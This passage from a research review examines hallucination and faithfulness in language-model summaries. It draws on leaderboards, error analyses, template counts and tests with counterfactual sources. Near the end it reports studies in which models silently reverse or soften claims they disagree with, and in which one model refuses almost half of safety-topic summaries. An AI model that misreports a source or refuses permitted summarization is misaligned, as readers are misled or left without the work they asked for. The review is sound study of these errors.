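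This design applies to models fine-tuned on reference summaries. For a large language model that summarizes from a prompt alone, the researchers would have to put the phrases into news reports and continue pretraining the model on those reports, much as Tong and colleagues did with their invented people.

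## Large language models as summarizers, 2024 to 2026

BART learned the "letters from African journalists" opening from XSum's reference summaries. A large language model usually gets only a text and an instruction to summarize it, so it has no reference summaries to imitate and no reason to add what they add. It may still have learned common phrases and associations in pretraining, or in later training on example answers and preferred answers.

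Studies of these newer models measure how often the models add or change content, and how closely they follow a source that contradicts what they have learned. None of the studies counts how often a common phrase appears in a summary without support from the source.

### Hallucination rates

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard of summarizers. In late 2025 it moved to a new set of more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some of them 32,000 tokens long. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, not its own knowledge. HHEM, Vectara's detection model, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarize, so Vectara also reports how many articles each model summarized.

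Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new articles, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. All these models date from 2025, so the figures don't cover models released in 2026.

The rates also depend on the detector. Vectara's researchers discuss the limits of existing detectors in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search). Their alternative is FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges new text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.9% for GPT-4o, but these cover answering questions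 and turning data into text as well as summarization.

A 2026 result on easier texts is much better. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarize short documents that each reported one main claim. When the claim agreed with what the model had learned, about 99% of its summaries reported it faithfully. The test checked only that claim, so a summary could pass with an error elsewhere.

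Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, measured the share of statements that were unsupported, rather than the share of summaries containing an error. They had 14 models summarize 1,278 CNN/DailyMail articles, then used GPT-3.5 to split each summary into separate facts and judge whether the article supported them. About 3% of GPT-4's statements were unsupported, 2% of Llama 3 70B's and 9% of OLMo 7B's. These rates aren't comparable with Vectara's much higher ones, because a summary contains many statements and any of them can be wrong. If each statement has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with ten statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

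As a checker, GPT-3.5 agreed with human judgments on 91% of a sample of 100 statements. At that level of agreement, it can't reliably distinguish a model with a 2% error rate from one with 3%, but it can more reliably show that OLMo did worse than both.

### Misreading the source or adding to it

Ravichander and colleagues also checked 100 unsupported statements by hand to see what kinds of errors the models made. The statements, which excluded unclear cases, came from the summarizers with the best scores (ten of the 14, according to the published figures). In 83, the model misstated the article's content, often by giving the wrong person, thing or action. The other 17 added content from outside the article, and OLMo 7B produced 11 of those.

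In a further sample of 50 errors by OLMo, 46% were outside content. If the same share held in the first sample, OLMo supplied about 24 of the 100 statements. Only 6 of the other nine models' roughly 76 errors, or 8%, would then be outside content. This rough estimate suggests that such additions were rare in the stronger models.

In the systems Maynez and colleagues tested on XSum, extrinsic hallucinations were more than three times as common as intrinsic ones. The newer models' reversal of this pattern on CNN/DailyMail is encouraging, but part of it is probably due to the articles, since CNN/DailyMail gives a summarizer less missing information to fill in than XSum does. A fair comparison would test the newer models on XSum.

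A misreading can still come from frequency bias. BART contradicted an article by calling a French writer South Korean, but the error came from an association with the writer's name. Ravichander and colleagues classified errors by how they related to the article, but did not check whether the wrong name or action was more common in training text than the right one.

#### What a search of the pretraining data found

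OLMo's pretraining data is public, so the researchers could search it for the source of the model's additions. The sample of 50 contained about 23 extrinsic errors, of which 87% included a fact specific enough to search for and about 30% added a time or date. For each searchable fact, the researchers read ten relevant documents from the pretraining data and found no evidence for it.

This search was too small to show that the facts were absent from the pretraining data, which can contain thousands of documents about the same event. Frequency bias also doesn't require the facts to be there. If a model adds "on Thursday" because news reports often mention Thursday, no document has to place that particular event on a Thursday. A better test would be to compare how often "Thursday" and the other days appear in similar reports.

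Ravichander and colleagues found more matches in two other tasks. In text simplification, 65% of 49 hallucinated terms occurred in pretraining data, though most ordinary terms would occur in a collection that size. In programming, models tried to import software packages that don't exist, and 28 of OLMo's 73 invented package names appeared in its pretraining data. One was "your_project_directory", which looks like a placeholder for readers of a tutorial to replace. This is close to a stock phrase in the wrong place, but they recorded only whether each name occurred, not how often.

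### Repeated sentence patterns

Large language models have habits of phrasing when they summarize. Shaib and colleagues looked for templates, or recurring sequences of parts of speech, in summaries of news, film reviews, and the medical trials in Cochrane reviews. They treated the 100 most common sequences in each set as templates. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one six-word template and the number of templates per 100 words.

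| Summaries by | Films (%) | Films, per 100 words | Cochrane (%) | Cochrane, per 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 46.4 | 4.0 | 83.3 | 4.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 97.0 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.2 | 15.1 | 99.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 4.1 | 95.7 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's film summaries contain a template, compared with under half of the human-written ones. But the rates per 100 words are almost equal, so most of the difference comes from summary length. Even per word, Llama 3 70B uses templates almost four times as often as people do.

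Only two of the nine prompted models used more templates per word than the Cochrane authors, and GPT-4o used fewer than a quarter as many. This contrasts with the systems that wrote "insufficient evidence" in up to 65% of their summaries. But the prompt asked for a meta-analysis, so the models may have written a different kind of text from the authors' short conclusions. Counting all common patterns could also miss overuse of a single sentence.

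Decoding search doesn't seem to cause these patterns. Shaib and colleagues compared greedy decoding with nine sampling settings on OLMo's film summaries. The share of summaries containing a template stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%, and the rate stayed between 3.9 and 4.3 templates per 100 words. Sampling left these patterns about as common as before, though it should make the output more varied when details such as a footballer's position are missing.

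Frequency in training is a more likely explanation. Most of OLMo's templates are common in its pretraining data. Their median frequency rank there was about 338, compared with 9,651 for other randomly drawn patterns.

A summary can use a common sentence pattern without hallucinating. Mistral described one film as "a poignant exploration of friendship". Another summary could use the same sequence of parts of speech to give the opposite verdict, calling a film "a clumsy imitation of Hitchcock". Whether either phrase is faithful depends on the reviews being summarized. Shaib and colleagues didn't compare the summaries with their sources, so their results show that prompted models still produce common patterns but don't show that they still make unsupported claims.

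### Sources that contradict what a model has learned

If a model tends to write what was common in its training data, it should make more mistakes when the source gives an unfamiliar or false version of the facts. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with nine open models. They used data-to-text generation, in which a model turns a short list of facts into sentences, so the results may not carry over to summaries.

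The facts came from questions about local Czech and Slovak knowledge. The researchers made a counterfactual version by replacing names, dates and other items with real ones of the same type, and a fictional version by replacing them with invented ones. They had 912 sets of facts in all three versions, and each model wrote about them in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany.

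Another language model, Kimi K3, scored every output for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 when the supplied facts were true, 4.46 when they were fictional and 4.44 when they were counterfactual. The difference between true and counterfactual facts was 0.049, about 1% of the scale. An instruction to treat the supplied facts as authoritative lowered the overall average slightly, by 0.012.

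#### The choice of judge

When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same outputs, the difference grew to 0.177. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi more because its scores exactly matched the human scores on 71% of 108 test outputs, compared with 48% for DeepSeek. If they had used only DeepSeek, they might have reported a clear preference for familiar facts that was largely an artifact of the judge.

Even the small difference in Kimi's scores may come from Kimi's bias as a judge. On 648 outputs that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This bias of 0.19 points in favor of true facts is about four times the measured difference. The 648 outputs included an unusually large share of difficult cases, so one can't simply subtract the bias from the full results.

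The judges disagreed more about hallucinations than about overall scores. For the two largest models, Kimi marked unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs, depending on whether the model itself had classified the facts as true, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek marked it in 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.7% of outputs, respectively.

For the three smallest models, Kimi found hallucinations in 3.6% of outputs when the model being tested had classified the facts as true and in 12.8% when it had classified them as fictional. The higher rate may mostly reflect the outputs of Tiny Aya, which made about four fifths of the "fictional" classifications in that group, so the difference may not be evidence that unfamiliar input causes hallucination.

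#### Obscure facts are an easy test

The models often hadn't learned the true facts. Even the best one classified the facts correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that has never learned an album's release date has no competing date to write. Choosing local facts kept the test data out of the models' memory, but it also weakened the conflict the researchers wanted to measure.

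One of the clearest errors involved a famous event, the Battle of White Mountain, fought near Prague in 1620. The data dated it to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. Frequency bias predicts this error, since the true date is probably far more common in training text. But this is a single example, and the researchers didn't count how often either date appeared in that text.

### When training teaches a model to change the source

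Zahraei and colleagues found much larger effects in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their main claim. In each pair, one claim agreed with what models generally treat as true, and the other contradicted it. The documents averaged 264 words, and each presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The subjects included health misinformation, social bias, factual errors and mathematics, with historical, moral and political questions as controls.

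A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Across 22 models and saved training stages, the pass rate was 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points higher for agreeable claims than for contradictory ones. The gap for Llama 3.1 was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, passing on only 66.7% of the contradictory documents. But on safety topics, it refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. A refusal may be unhelpful, but a reversed claim is more dangerous because readers cannot detect it from the summary alone.

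#### The effect of preference training

To find when the gap appeared, the researchers compared versions of Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, from before and after direct preference optimization.

| Model | Gap after training on example answers | Gap after preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

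For Tulu 3 70B on safety topics, silent reversals rose from 6.2% of summaries to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models learn from the preference data to avoid repeating harmful claims, and that they do the same in summaries, where they should report the source's claims. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs in a separate run so that the faithful summary was preferred, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

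Safety training is only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B without safety data, the final gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety topics but got slightly worse on facts and mathematics. The researchers attribute the departures on facts and mathematics mainly to the models' own knowledge.

The wording of the source also matters. In a test on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models given a direct prompt produced unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time. They mostly softened claims. Across this prompt and another that told the models to reason first, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim without saying so. Changing "confirmed" to "claims" counted as unfaithful, though many careful human editors would do the same.

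#### Whether frequency plays a part

Zahraei and colleagues didn't measure how often the claims appeared in training data. A model may be confident of a fact because the fact appeared often in its training data, as Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's test with capital cities suggests. But Tulu 3 70B's gap grew sevenfold after preference training, though its pretraining was the same, so the frequency of a claim in pretraining can't explain that growth by itself. In mathematics, a model can also reject a false answer because it has worked out the right one.

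OLMo 3 would allow a direct test, because its training data is public. Researchers could count how often each factual claim and its contradiction occur, then check whether the gap is larger for pairs whose counts differ more. They would have to analyze safety topics separately, since preference training has its own effect there.

This study differs less from Kochelka and colleagues' than it first appears. The Czech and Slovak facts were often unfamiliar to the models, while Zahraei and colleagues chose most of their claims to contradict something the models had learned well. On the control questions, where the models had no firm answer, the gap was close to zero. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer from the document instead of a summary, the average gap across 19 open models and training stages was 30.6 points on safety topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5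 on the controls.

The 9.5-point figure is the fairest one to compare with the data-to-text result, and it suggests that prior knowledge has a real but limited influence when the source contradicts a well-known fact. Differences between judges are unlikely to explain the largest gaps on safety topics, because a reversed claim is easy to recognize, but they could matter more for softened wording.

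### When the source has nothing to say

Both studies gave the models a false or unfamiliar statement, whereas the invented arrests and the footballer's position appeared in summaries of sources that left a detail out. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) came closer to that case in *From Single to Multi*. They asked five models to summarize what news articles or conversations said about a given topic, and told them to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. In 250 cases, the documents didn't discuss the topic.

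GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of these cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining 71% of the time on news. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew, perhaps because longer inputs contained more material that seemed related. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may decline more reliably.

The researchers also examined more than 700 statements from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries on a requested topic, between 52% and 79% of each model's errors were statements that added little, such as restatements of the topic or general remarks. Fabrications made up at most 9% of each model's errors, and none of GPT-4o's 55 errors were fabrications. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash often ended their summaries with one or two "takeaway" statements, which resemble a stock ending but are usually harmless.

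Belem and colleagues count these empty statements as hallucinations, along with material on the wrong topic. Their figure of up to 75% hallucinated content in a summary is therefore much higher than the share that contradicts or goes beyond the source. The manual check covered only requested topics that the documents discussed, so it doesn't show whether the summaries of missing topics contained common details, irrelevant material from the documents or something else.

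Asking a model for a summary on a particular topic puts some of the same pressure on it to supply details the article lacks as XSum's references put on BART. The pressure would be stronger if a user asked for the player, position and contract length in a transfer report, because leaving one blank would look like a failure to follow the instruction. Researchers could make such requests for articles that omit one of these details and compare the model's guesses with the most common values in similar reports. They could also request a plain summary of the same articles to see whether the model adds the missing detail without being asked.
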